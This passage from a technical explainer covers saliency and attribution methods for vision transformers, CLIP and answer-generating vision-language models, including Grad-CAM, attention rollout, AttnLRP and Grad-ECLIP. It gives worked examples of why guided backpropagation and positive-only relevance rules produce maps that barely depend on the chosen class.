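A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, which is common in comparisons of saliency methods, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens, each with 768 numbers. The network adds learned numbers to each token to encode the patch's position. It also inserts a class token, which has no patch of its own. After the last layer, the classifier computes the class scores from the class token alone.

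The tokens then pass through 12 blocks. Each block starts with attention, which moves information between positions. The network computes three vectors from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. Token i then receives a weighted sum of all the values:

a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m/√d)

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here d is the length of the query, and the attention weight a_ij is the share that token i takes from token j. Each block runs several copies of this computation, called heads, in parallel and adds the result to the token through a skip connection. It then passes each token separately through a small network of two linear layers and adds that output too.

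Between those two layers is usually a GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU:

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

A GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an input of −1, a ReLU has an output and a slope of zero, while a GELU has an output of about −0.16 and a slope of about −0.08. The guided rule keeps a signal only at an active unit, but a GELU has no sharp boundary between active and inactive. The deconvnet removes negative signals because ReLU activations are never negative, but GELU activations can be. Software can still treat positive inputs as "active", but neither rule covers attention.

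Layer normalisation also changes the calculation. Before each of the two steps in a block, it subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so a change to one number affects all of them.

### Grad-CAM on a grid of tokens

Grad-CAM carries over if each of the 768 positions in a token takes the place of a feature map:

1. Run the photograph forward and keep the tokens from a chosen block.
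2. Send the class score back to those tokens.
3. Drop the class token, which leaves 196 patch tokens.
4. Arrange them, and their gradients, in the 14 by 14 grid of the original patches.
5. Average each position's gradient over the grid to get its weight.
6. Multiply, add and remove negative values, then enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

Grad-CAM gives a blank map when applied to the output of the last block, even though this seems the natural counterpart to the last convolutional layer that Grad-CAM normally uses. The classifier reads only the class token, and no attention follows the last block, so changing a patch token there can't affect the score. As Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, every token except the class token therefore has a gradient of zero. Step 3 removes the class token, which leaves only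 tokens with zero gradient.

In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the patch tokens from the second-to-last block, where they can still affect the score through the last block's attention. Chefer and colleagues used the class token's attention weights in the last block as the feature map. Both papers call the result Grad-CAM, so the caption of a transformer's "Grad-CAM" map should state which block and quantity it came from. In transformers that average their patch tokens before classifying, the last block's patch tokens do affect the score, so Grad-CAM can use them directly.

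A token's activations can also be negative, whereas a convolutional feature map after a ReLU is zero where its pattern is absent. An activation of −3 with a weight of −2 adds 6 to the map, so a bright cell doesn't necessarily mean that the network detected something there.

A more basic problem is that a token may no longer represent its own patch. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) call a token local if the network computed it from one patch without influence from the others. Tokens stop being local at the first attention layer. Skip connections carry a token's earlier content forward, which probably keeps it tied to its patch to some extent, but ordinary training does not require this. If a token from a patch of sky holds information about the dog, Grad-CAM highlights the sky. A limited receptive field restricts this kind of error in many convolutional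 networks, but a transformer's token can draw on the whole photograph from the first block.

Jeanneret and colleagues avoid mixing information between patches by using a modified architecture, the Hindered Transformer. Its patch tokens never attend to one another, and its class token only collects information from them. The class score is then a sum of one term per token, which gives a map without a backward pass. The method requires training a new, somewhat less accurate model, so it can't explain an existing one. The terms also don't show how the score would change if a patch were removed, because the attention weights on the other patches would change too.

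### Combining attention with gradients

Attention weights resemble a saliency map because they show how much the class token takes from each patch. But they are the same for every class, and they leave out the rest of the network. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive blocks to follow information through the network, but it also gives one map for all classes.

Chefer and colleagues made rollout depend on the class. For each block b, they compute two quantities for every attention weight: its gradient ∇A, and its relevance R, calculated by a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They multiply the two, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

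Ā_b = I + mean over heads of (∇A_b ⊙ R_b)⁺

C = Ā_1 · Ā_2 · … · Ā_B

Block 1 is closest to the output. The identity matrix I represents the skip connection, through which each token keeps its own content. The map is the class token's row of C, with the class token's own entry removed and the remaining entries arranged as a grid and enlarged.

Suppose, as a small example of the multiplication, that there are only a class token and two patches. In the last block, the class token's row of Ā is (1, 0.3, 0.1), so the first patch looks three times as important as the second. In the block before, the first patch's token took information from the second, so its row is (0, 1, 0.5), and the other rows contain only the identity. The class token's row of the product is then (1, 0.3, 0.25), because 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 is added to the second patch's 0.1. The method therefore tracks some of the mixing between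 tokens that Grad-CAM leaves out.

In Chefer and colleagues' own tests, using the last block alone did only moderately worse than multiplying all the blocks. The method also discards negative products, so it can't show evidence against a class. A later version drops the relevance term and multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

### Relevance rules for transformers

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead extends layer-wise relevance propagation to every step of a transformer. In the table, R is the relevance arriving from above, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

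| Step in the network | Relevance passed down |
|---|---|
| Linear layer, z_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j | Σ_j w_ji x_i R_j / (z_j + ε) to input i |
| GELU | R, unchanged |
| Softmax with inputs x_i and outputs s_i | x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j) |
| Attention weights times values, O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip | Σ_p A_ji V_ip R_jp / (2 O_jp + ε) to weight A_ji, and the same terms summed over j to value V_ip |
| Normalisation | R, unchanged |

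The 2 in the fourth row splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. For example, if attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 multiply values of 1 and 2, the products are 0.8 and 0.4, and the output is 1.2. If the output has a relevance of 1.2, the first weight and the first value get 0.4 each, and the second weight and the second value get 0.2 each.

The softmax rule does not preserve total relevance. Inputs of 2 and 0 give outputs of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has 0, the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remainder to a hidden bias, reasoning that a softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

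The normalisation rule corrects a serious fault in gradient times input. Doubling all of a token's numbers leaves its normalised values almost unchanged, with the only difference due to a tiny constant in the denominator. The products of gradient and input across a normalisation layer therefore add up to almost zero, by the same argument that made them add up to the score in a ReLU network without biases. Unmodified gradient times input would lose nearly all the relevance at that layer. The rule avoids this by treating the standard deviation as a constant.

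*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies AttnLRP to forecasting models, writes it as the input times an altered gradient, computed in one backward pass, so its rules need no separate algorithm. AttnLRP therefore belongs with guided backpropagation and other methods that alter the backward rules, and like theirs, its output is not a derivative of the score.

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They blanked out the most relevant parts of each image first, repeated the test starting with the least relevant parts, and measured the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better. AttnLRP scored 6.19, the later version of Chefer and colleagues' method 2.60, Integrated Gradients 1.54 and Grad-CAM (based on the last attention map) 0.27. SmoothGrad scored −0.04, no better than a random order at 0.01. On a convolutional network,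 its maps had looked more coherent than the others.

Little of AttnLRP's lead here comes from its new attention rules. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues replace the linear rule in the table with the γ-rule, which reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions. The same replacement raised the score of an older relevance method that sends nothing back through the softmax from 2.53 to 6.06. The result depends heavily on γ, which users have to tune.

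### Comparisons on ViT-B/16

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) ran a broader benchmark, explaining ViT-B/16's predicted class for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Deletion is the predicted class's average probability as pixels are removed in order of saliency, and insertion is its average probability as they are restored. Both scores are averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements.

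| Method | Source of the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Features weighted by gradients | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | Averaged gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | Gradients with respect to attention weights | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.006 |
| Bidirectional attention | Attention and gradients | 0.160 | 0.596 | 0.254 |
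| ViT-CX | Masking patch tokens | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.860 |
| MDA | Searching for the best order of patches | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| TIS | Removing sets of tokens | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| AHA | A second network trained to make maps | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA, refined on each image | The same, with three gradient steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA, their own method, to do well on deletion and insertion, so its lead on those measures is unsurprising. TIS did better than the refined AHA on a different measure, how far the class probability falls when only the highlighted regions remain (11.2% against 12.5%). On ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches, the refined AHA did better (7.8% against 9.7%). AHA's maps follow the outlines of objects closely, while the other methods produce patch-sized blocks. But some of that sharpness may come from the second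 network's own pretrained image features and not from the classifier.

For a map from a single backward pass, LeGrad is a much better choice than Grad-CAM on this evidence. TIS is more accurate but takes nearly 200 times as long as LeGrad, or about 16 hours instead of 5 minutes for 50,000 images. The main comparison leaves out AttnLRP, and its scores are on a different scale from those of Achtibat and colleagues, so we can't tell from the two studies whether AttnLRP beats TIS.

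### Image-text models

An image-text model such as CLIP has no fixed list of classes. One encoder turns the photograph into a vector F_I, another turns a piece of text into a vector F_T, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. The output to send back is their cosine similarity:

S = F_I·F_T / (‖F_I‖ ‖F_T‖)

The text plays the part of the class, so changing the text changes the question that the map answers.

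Zhao and colleagues designed Grad-ECLIP for this score. It uses the last block but avoids the zero gradients, because it works with the patches' values, which enter the class token through attention:

1. Send the similarity back to the attention output of the class token, which gives a weight w_c = ∂S/∂o_c for each of its numbers.
2. For each patch i, multiply its value vector by these weights and add the products.
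3. Multiply the sum by λ_i, which measures how well the patch's key matches the class token's query.
4. Set negative results to zero and enlarge the grid.

H_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_c λ_i v_ic)

If λ_i were the attention weight, the terms inside the brackets would add up exactly to w·o, the linear approximation of the score. Zhao and colleagues found that attention weights concentrate on very few patches, so they instead set λ_i to the match between query and key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If three patches have matches of 6, 4 and 0, their attention weights are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, while their λ values are 1, 0.67 and 0. The second patch therefore looks far more important in the map than it was in the network's own sum. They also run the model with one attention head instead of several when making a map. Both changes give cleaner maps, but the maps no longer exactly describe the computation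 that produced the original similarity.

Grad-ECLIP still did well on CLIP's ViT-B/16 version in a test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with the name of the correct class as the text. Here deletion and insertion measure classification accuracy over the first half of the pixels, so the numbers are not comparable with the table above. Grad-ECLIP scored 0.246 on deletion and 0.384 on insertion, against 0.342 and 0.268 for Grad-CAM. CLIPSurgery, which compares each patch directly with the text, scored about the same as Grad-ECLIP on insertion (0.383) but did worse on deletion (0.312). The brightest point of the map was on the object in 89% of images with Grad-ECLIP and 18% with Grad-CAM.

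The maps respond to verbs as well as nouns. For "holding", the map highlighted a person's hands, and for "standing", the legs. The same procedure on the text encoder shows which words contributed to the match. But a similarity can be computed for any text, whether or not it describes the picture, so a clear map is not evidence that the description is correct. For "white horse" and a picture with no white horse, the map highlighted the horses that were there.

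Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Accuracy rose from 67.6% without maps to 80.0% with them. Everyone answered the questions without maps first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

### Models that write answers

A model that answers questions about a picture scores every possible next token (a word or part of one). A saliency map explains the score of one generated token, given the picture, the question and the answer so far, so each token has its own map. Some tokens depend mostly on the preceding text. After "salt and", for example, a model may well write "pepper" whatever the picture shows, but a normalised map for "pepper" would still look vivid.

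Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, use the probability of the answer's first token. This suits yes-or-no questions, where the first token is the answer, but it is a poor guide to the rest of a long description. They argue that gradients through the image encoder are an unreliable guide to what influenced such answers, because the answers depend on how the picture and the text interact. Their method uses no gradients and searches for a small set of regions by masking the picture and rerunning the model. On RePOPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present, a single change to the picture based on these regions repaired 94.4% of the cases tested for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.0% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

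### Choosing a target for segmentation

A segmentation model classifies every pixel, so it has a separate score for each class at each location. The usual solution is to choose a class and a region and combine the scores inside it. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, use the mean probability p_c of class c inside a mask M:

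s_c = Σ_uv M_uv p_c,uv / Σ_uv M_uv

The mask M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The region can be the one the model predicted, the labelled object or a single doubtful pixel, and the choice changes what the map explains. Averaging logits instead of probabilities avoids mixing in evidence against other classes. The result is a single number to backpropagate, and the rest of the procedure is the same as for a classifier. Seg-Grad-CAM then weights the feature maps as Grad-CAM does, and Seg-XRes-CAM weights each cell separately, like HiResCAM.

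The map may extend beyond the mask. If covering the highlighted pixels outside the mask changes the score, the model used those pixels, as it used the tracks in Draelos and Carin's train example. Sakib and colleagues nevertheless count such a change as a fault.

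## What a map takes from the image, the weights and the chosen class

Every saliency map is computed from an image, a set of weights and a chosen output, but some methods barely use one of the three. In the three-unit network, the deconvnet produced the same map for both classes, and it would have produced that map for any image. A map that doesn't depend on the chosen class can't explain why the network gave that class its score, however clear it looks.

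### Where the photograph enters

Convolutions and fully connected layers use fixed weights in the backward pass, so this step is the same for every photograph. A plain gradient map depends on the photograph only through the ReLU mask, which records which units were active, and the pooling switches. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, call these records "bottleneck information" because they leave out the strength of the activations. The records can still describe a photograph in detail. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 feature maps of 224 by 224 units, so its mask alone has about 3.2 million on-or-off entries, while the photograph has 150,528 numbers.

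| Method | What it takes from the photograph |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ReLU masks and pooling switches |
| SmoothGrad | The masks and switches of many noisy copies |
| Deconvnet | Pooling switches only |
| Guided backpropagation | ReLU masks and pooling switches |
| Grad-CAM | The activations of the chosen layer, and the masks and switches above it |
| Integrated Gradients | Each pixel's difference from the baseline, and the masks and switches at every point on the path |

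In a vision transformer, the attention weights, the slopes of the GELUs and the scaling in layer normalisation replace the masks and switches.

Swapping the two pixels of the three-unit network's image shows how the masks affect the maps. For the swapped image, (1, 2), the ReLUs receive −1, 3 and 1, so h₁ turns off and h₃ turns on. The score for class A falls from 1 to −1, and the maps for that class change as follows.

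| Method | Map for image (2, 1) | Map for image (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, −5) | (−3, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (4, −4) | (−2, 2) |
| Deconvnet | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |

The weights and the class are the same in both columns, so the changes come entirely from the two units that switched. The deconvnet map stays the same because this network has no pooling switches. Subtracting the average brightness from the image gives (0.5, −0.5) for the first image and (−0.5, 0.5) for the second. The guided map is an exact multiple of this result, so it is in effect a drawing of the image.

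In a network with pooling, the deconvnet's output depends on the image through the switches. Zeiler and Fergus note that the switch settings are specific to each image, which is why their reconstructions resemble pieces of it. The deconvnet therefore needed switches in the comparison by Springenberg and colleagues, while guided backpropagation could use the ReLU masks instead.

Mahendran and Vedaldi separated the effects of these ingredients by combining four rules for the ReLU with two rules for max-pooling. One pooling rule used the switches, and the other put each value in the centre of its window. Judging by eye, they found that edges appeared only when the ReLU rule removed negative backward signals. Even without switches, the guided rule gave recognisable outlines, arguably crisper than the deconvnet's with switches. They concluded that sharpness depends mostly on removing negative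 signals, then on the ReLU masks, and least on the switches.

The switches nevertheless hold more information about the photograph than the masks do, at least for a network trained to extract it. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from a classifier's output together with its masks, its switches or both. The error was 36% lower with switches than with masks, and using both lowered it by a further 15%. A trained network can probably use positional information that a backward pass through fixed filters cannot.

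### Why the guided rule redraws the image

Nie and colleagues explain why guided maps resemble photographs by analysing an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. Its weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

Take one patch y of the photograph and one filter w of the same size, both written as lists of numbers. The filter splits into a part along the patch and a part r at right angles to it:

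w = a · y/‖y‖ + r

Here ‖y‖ is the length of the patch as a vector. The filter's response to the patch is a‖y‖, so the unit is active exactly when a is positive. The part r has no influence on this. Among the active filters, r is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so it averages to zero. The number a has lost its negative values, so its average is positive. Counting inactive filters as zero, the average over all filters is:

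average of w · 1[w·y > 0] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

The active filters therefore average to a vector that points along the patch, although none of them was designed to detect it.

For example, take eight two-pixel filters of length 1 that point in directions 45° apart. On the patch (2, 1), the active ones are (0.71, −0.71), (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). Their sum is (2.41, 1), which points in nearly the same direction as the patch. The four inactive filters add up to (−2.41, −1), so the sum of all eight is zero.

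The three backward rules add up these filters differently. Each filter's unit receives a signal from the chosen class, and in a random network this signal is equally likely to be positive or negative.

- Guided backpropagation adds only active filters with positive signals, so the sum points along the patch. Putting all the patches back in their places approximately redraws the photograph. Another class has different signals, but with enough filters the average is the same.
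- The plain gradient also uses only active filters, but gives them positive and negative signals in equal measure. The sum averages to zero, which leaves noise.
- The deconvnet keeps only positive signals but includes the inactive filters, which cancel the active ones. This also leaves noise.

The formula divides each patch by its length, so a faint patch appears as strong as a vivid one. Nie and colleagues recover the photograph itself by assuming that all patches have the same length. In real photographs the lengths vary, so the theory predicts a version of the photograph with more even contrast.

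Larger filters need more averaging. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

Max-pooling makes the deconvnet behave much like guided backpropagation. The largest value in a pooling window is positive unless every unit in the window was off, so unpooling sends most signals to active units even though the deconvnet doesn't check whether they were active. If each unit in a 2 by 2 window were on half the time, independently of the others, the selected unit would be off in one window out of 16. Neighbouring units tend to be off together, so the real share is probably higher. Adding filters does not eliminate the signals sent to inactive units, and Nie and colleagues suggest that these signals may cause the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

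### Pictures from networks that have learned nothing

Nie and colleagues tested the theory on a photograph of a tabby cat. Their random convolutional network had 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which moved two pixels at a time. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient and the deconvnet produced noise.

As a control, Nie and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, and all three methods produced noise. Each unit has 150,528 weights, compared with 147 for a convolutional filter, so 4,096 units are far too few to average out the randomness. They then shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and raised the number of units to 70,000, but the guided backpropagation map was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters. The convolutional network probably also benefits from overlapping patches,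 because each pixel belongs to about a dozen of them.

Adding max-pooling to the random convolutional network made the deconvnet picture recognisable too, as the theory predicts, and did not change the pictures from the other two methods. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both reproduced fine details of the photograph, although such a network cannot distinguish between classes of object. A sharp picture of an object is therefore not evidence that the network has learned to recognise it.

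Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, show that the weights need not be Gaussian, as long as the filters point in all directions equally often. In VGG-16, random weights spread evenly around a ring gave maps that matched the photograph about as well as Gaussian weights did. Independent weights drawn evenly from −1 to 1, which make the filters point in some directions more often than others, did significantly worse. When the researchers switched from the true derivative to the guided rule one layer at a time, starting at the top, the match tended to improve with each layer.

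### What training changes

After training, a network's filters no longer point equally in all directions. Many filters in the first layer detect edges, so a patch of plain sky activates few of them and mostly disappears from the guided map. Later layers remove further patterns. In a trained VGG-16, the guided map keeps the object's outlines and loses much of the background. Nie and colleagues compared this map with the output of an edge detector that subtracts from each pixel the value of its left-hand neighbour. The two pictures looked similar, but the edge detector's showed background edges that were missing from the guided map.

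They then tested which layers do this filtering by loading trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and leaving the later layers random. The guided map lost more background as more convolutional layers received trained weights. Once the trained weights reached the first layer of the last convolutional block, loading them into the remaining layers made almost no difference, even though these include the fully connected layers that turn features into class scores.

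They also randomised one layer of the trained network at a time, which other researchers do as a general test of maps. A random first layer blurred the map. A random layer in the third block gave a clean map that kept much of the background, and one in the fifth block gave a clean map without the background. The early layers therefore shape the guided map the most.

To measure how much the chosen class affects the map, Nie and colleagues made maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images and computed the Euclidean distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, whether the weights were random or trained. In the trained network, the distance was slightly smaller for guided backpropagation than for the deconvnet.

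In another experiment, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, while the guided and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same. The change in the gradient map is too little evidence for their conclusion that the plain gradient highlights the pixels that matter for the decision, because Smilkov and colleagues found that gradients also change greatly under invisible noise that leaves the label unchanged. The result for the other two methods is more informative, since a map that stays the same when the predicted class changes cannot explain either prediction.

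The theory is weakest for trained networks. Nie and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the class to VGG-16's first fully connected layer. They found that the histograms of two of its units' weights were very similar, and concluded that the guided maps for any two units in the layer are nearly the same. But a histogram shows how often each value occurs, not which input has it. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical histograms but select different inputs. The measured distances between maps support the conclusion much better than this argument.

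The derivation also assumes that the backward signals are independent of the filters and their activations. Zheng and colleagues point out that in deep networks, even with random weights, this fails once the guided rule has acted on a higher layer. They prove a replacement result for filters of equal length at right angles to one another. Random filters nearly meet this condition, while the trained filters of VGG-16 meet it less well and give maps that match the photograph less closely.

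Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation does "nothing but (partial) image recovery". This is fair with regard to the chosen class, but what the map leaves out of the image depends on the trained convolutional filters, so the map contains some information about which patterns those layers respond to. Zheng and colleagues recommend reading the map as the part of the input that the network used, not as a score for each pixel.

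### Starting from a different output

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the effect of the chosen output more directly. They ran a photograph through AlexNet once, kept the masks and switches from that forward pass, and began the backward pass from the most active unit of a layer, from another unit chosen at random, or from a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, especially when the backward pass began from a deep layer. This was true of the deconvnet, the guided rule and even the plain gradient.

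Mahendran and Vedaldi judged pictures by eye, so their finding for the plain gradient may be compatible with the large distances that Nie and colleagues measured, despite the apparent contradiction. Two speckled maps that are both brightest on the same dog look alike even if their values differ at almost every pixel, and a Euclidean distance counts all of those differences. If so, the plain gradient for a wrong class may still highlight the main object in the photograph, and the location of the bright area is weak evidence about the class.

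They also tested whether the maps find objects in general, using 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines. The photographs covered 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the 1,000 that the network had learned. For each photograph, they made a map for the highest-scoring class and passed it to GrabCut, a colour segmentation method related to the one that Simonyan and colleagues used. The table gives the average overlap with the hand-drawn outline.

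| Starting point for GrabCut | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Guided rule | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Fixed blob, no network | 46.3% | 46.3% |

The fixed blob is the crude baseline that Simonyan and colleagues' localisation test lacked. It shows that colour segmentation accounts for much of the score, and that gradient maps add about ten points. The deconvnet, the one method here that does not use the ReLU masks, adds only two, which suggests that the masks carry the information about where the object is. The sharper pictures from the guided rule did not lead to better outlines.

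### Backward rules that lose the later layers

Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) lose information about the chosen class for a different reason. They divide each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignore the negative ones, which the basic LRP rule keeps. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) analysed this positive-only rule in *When Explanations Lie*. Deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation also use it.

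The positive-only rule multiplies the signal at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose columns all point in the same direction. Every signal that enters at the top then produces the same pattern at the bottom, differing only in scale, and normalising the map removes that difference.

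Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit receives 70% of the relevance of the first unit in the layer above and 40% of the relevance of the second unit there. The second unit receives the rest. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit and the other with all its relevance on the second.

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
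| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

The two classes start with nothing in common, and after five layers their maps are almost identical.

Sixt and colleagues measured this in real networks by starting the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and recording how closely each pair aligned as it moved back through the layers. They used 200 images and several networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Under most of the altered rules, the cosine similarity rose to at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The pairs did not converge under the basic LRP rule or DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT passes positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, the pairs converged under DeepLIFT too.

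Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. With the positive-only rule on VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. They suggest that people overlooked the problem partly because the usual test datasets have one class of object per picture.

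The matrix proof does not cover guided backpropagation, because removing negative signals makes each backward step non-linear. For that case, Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues argue that, under both kinds of rule, removing negative terms pulls the signal towards the image at each layer. As evidence against the matrix account, they report that the maps lost much of their content when they set most of the top layers' weights to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in the fully connected layers. Randomising the same weights had little effect. This does not refute the proof by Sixt and colleagues, because deleting nearly all the weights can easily produce matrices with empty columns or columns at right angles to each other, and the proof excludes both.

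Several proposed fixes restore some of the maps' dependence on the class but do not remove the cause of the problem. One uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the fully connected layers could then make whole regions brighter or darker but could not change the details within them. Guided Grad-CAM has the same limitation. Contrastive excitation backpropagation (c-MWP) introduces negative values only at the last fully connected layer. Sixt and colleagues expect its maps to stop depending on the class in a network with more fully connected layers.

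The γ-rule that Achtibat and colleagues used for vision transformers also gives extra weight to positive contributions, and it approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. Users who raise γ to get a cleaner map should therefore check that the maps for two classes still differ. Sarpong and Commey list a modified backward rule among the hidden choices that lead to failures. When a caption gives the method only as "LRP", readers can't tell which rule was used. This matters because the positive-only rule can remove the map's dependence on the chosen class, while the basic rule preserves it.

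## Why saliency methods cannot generate images from the model alone

The outlines in a guided backpropagation map come from the input photograph, even when the map looks like an image the network generated to represent a class. Zeiler and Fergus stressed that their deconvnet pictures are not samples from the model, and the same is true of every saliency map. A sample is a random draw from a probability distribution over images. Two draws give different images, and over many draws each kind of image appears in proportion to its probability.

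The weights, the photograph and the class completely determine a saliency map, so there is no random draw, and computing it again gives the same map. SmoothGrad adds random noise, but only to average it out. Choosing the photograph at random would give a random map, but all the variety would come from the collection of photographs. The map's values are also derivatives or weighted activations, not pixel brightnesses, although software displays them as brightnesses.

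### The deconvnet without a photograph

Springenberg and colleagues came closest to a saliency method that doesn't need an input image. Their 12-layer ImageNet classifier had no pooling and therefore no switches, so the deconvnet's backward pass used only the filters and the unit where it started.

For the first three layers, this gave a clear patch for each filter. Striped patterns at particular angles usually appear in a vision network's first layer, but here they appeared only in the third, where a unit covers a patch 19 pixels wide. The method failed for higher layers because of what Springenberg and colleagues call invariance, meaning that a higher unit responds to too many variations of an object for one pattern to represent them all.

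In the three-unit network, h₁ responds when the first pixel is brighter than the second, h₃ responds when the second is brighter, and both raise the score for class A. Without a photograph to turn one of them off, the deconvnet adds their opposite patterns together, which is why it gives (2, −2) for every image. The sum shows only the stronger pattern, and if the two weights were equal, the patterns would cancel and leave a blank picture. A unit that detects dogs combines many such alternatives, and a photograph's ReLU mask selects the ones that apply. Even in the lower layers, where the method works, it produces one fixed picture per filter rather than a random sample.

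### Generating an image by gradient ascent

Activation maximisation does produce an image without a photograph. Simonyan and colleagues searched for an image x with a high class score, subject to a penalty on large pixel values:

maximise S_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search works as follows:

1. Start from an image in which every value is zero, which for this network stands for the average training image.
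2. Compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, exactly as for a plain gradient map.
3. Add a small multiple of the derivative to the image, and shrink every pixel value slightly to account for the penalty.
4. Repeat until the image settles, then add the average training image back.

A plain gradient map is therefore the direction in which a single step would raise the score fastest. *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues, 2018) similarly describes the deconvnet as one iteration of activation maximisation. This is only roughly right, because the deconvnet's ReLU rule does not give the true derivative.

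In a linear model, the map and the generated image agree. If S = w·x + b, the derivative of the objective is w − 2λx, which is zero at:

x = w/(2λ)

In a linear model, the generated image is a scaled copy of the weights, and so is the gradient map of every photograph. In a deep network, each step of generating the image can turn units on or off, so the gradient's direction changes as the image does.

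In the three-unit network, gradient ascent can produce an image that is not a scaled copy of the gradient map. Suppose the ascent starts from the image (2, 1), for class A with λ = 1. The gradient of the score is (3, −5) and the penalty contributes (−4, −2), so the first step is in the direction (−1, −7). If no unit switched on or off, the ascent would end at (1.5, −2.5), half the gradient map. But with steps of 0.1 times the derivative, the image reaches about (1.60, −1.77) after seven steps. The two pixels now have a negative sum, which turns off h₂, the unit that lowers the score. The gradient of the score is then (4, −4), and the ascent settles at (2, −2).

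| Starting image | Gradient map there | Image reached by ascent | Class A score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, −5) | (2, −2) | 1, 16 |
| (1, 2) | (−3, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1, 4 |

The network has two preferred inputs for the same class, and which one the ascent finds depends on where it starts. Each generated image is proportional to the gradient at that image, because the ascent stops only when this gradient balances the penalty. Neither is proportional to the gradient map at its starting image. The first image equals the earlier deconvnet map only by coincidence; with λ = 2 it would be (1, −1). If 0 stands for black, both images contain a pixel darker than black, so neither could be a photograph.

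Gradient ascent from the zero image fails here because all three ReLUs receive exactly 0, where software usually sets the slope to 0, so the image never changes. The biases in most real networks prevent this.

### Unconstrained ascent and image priors

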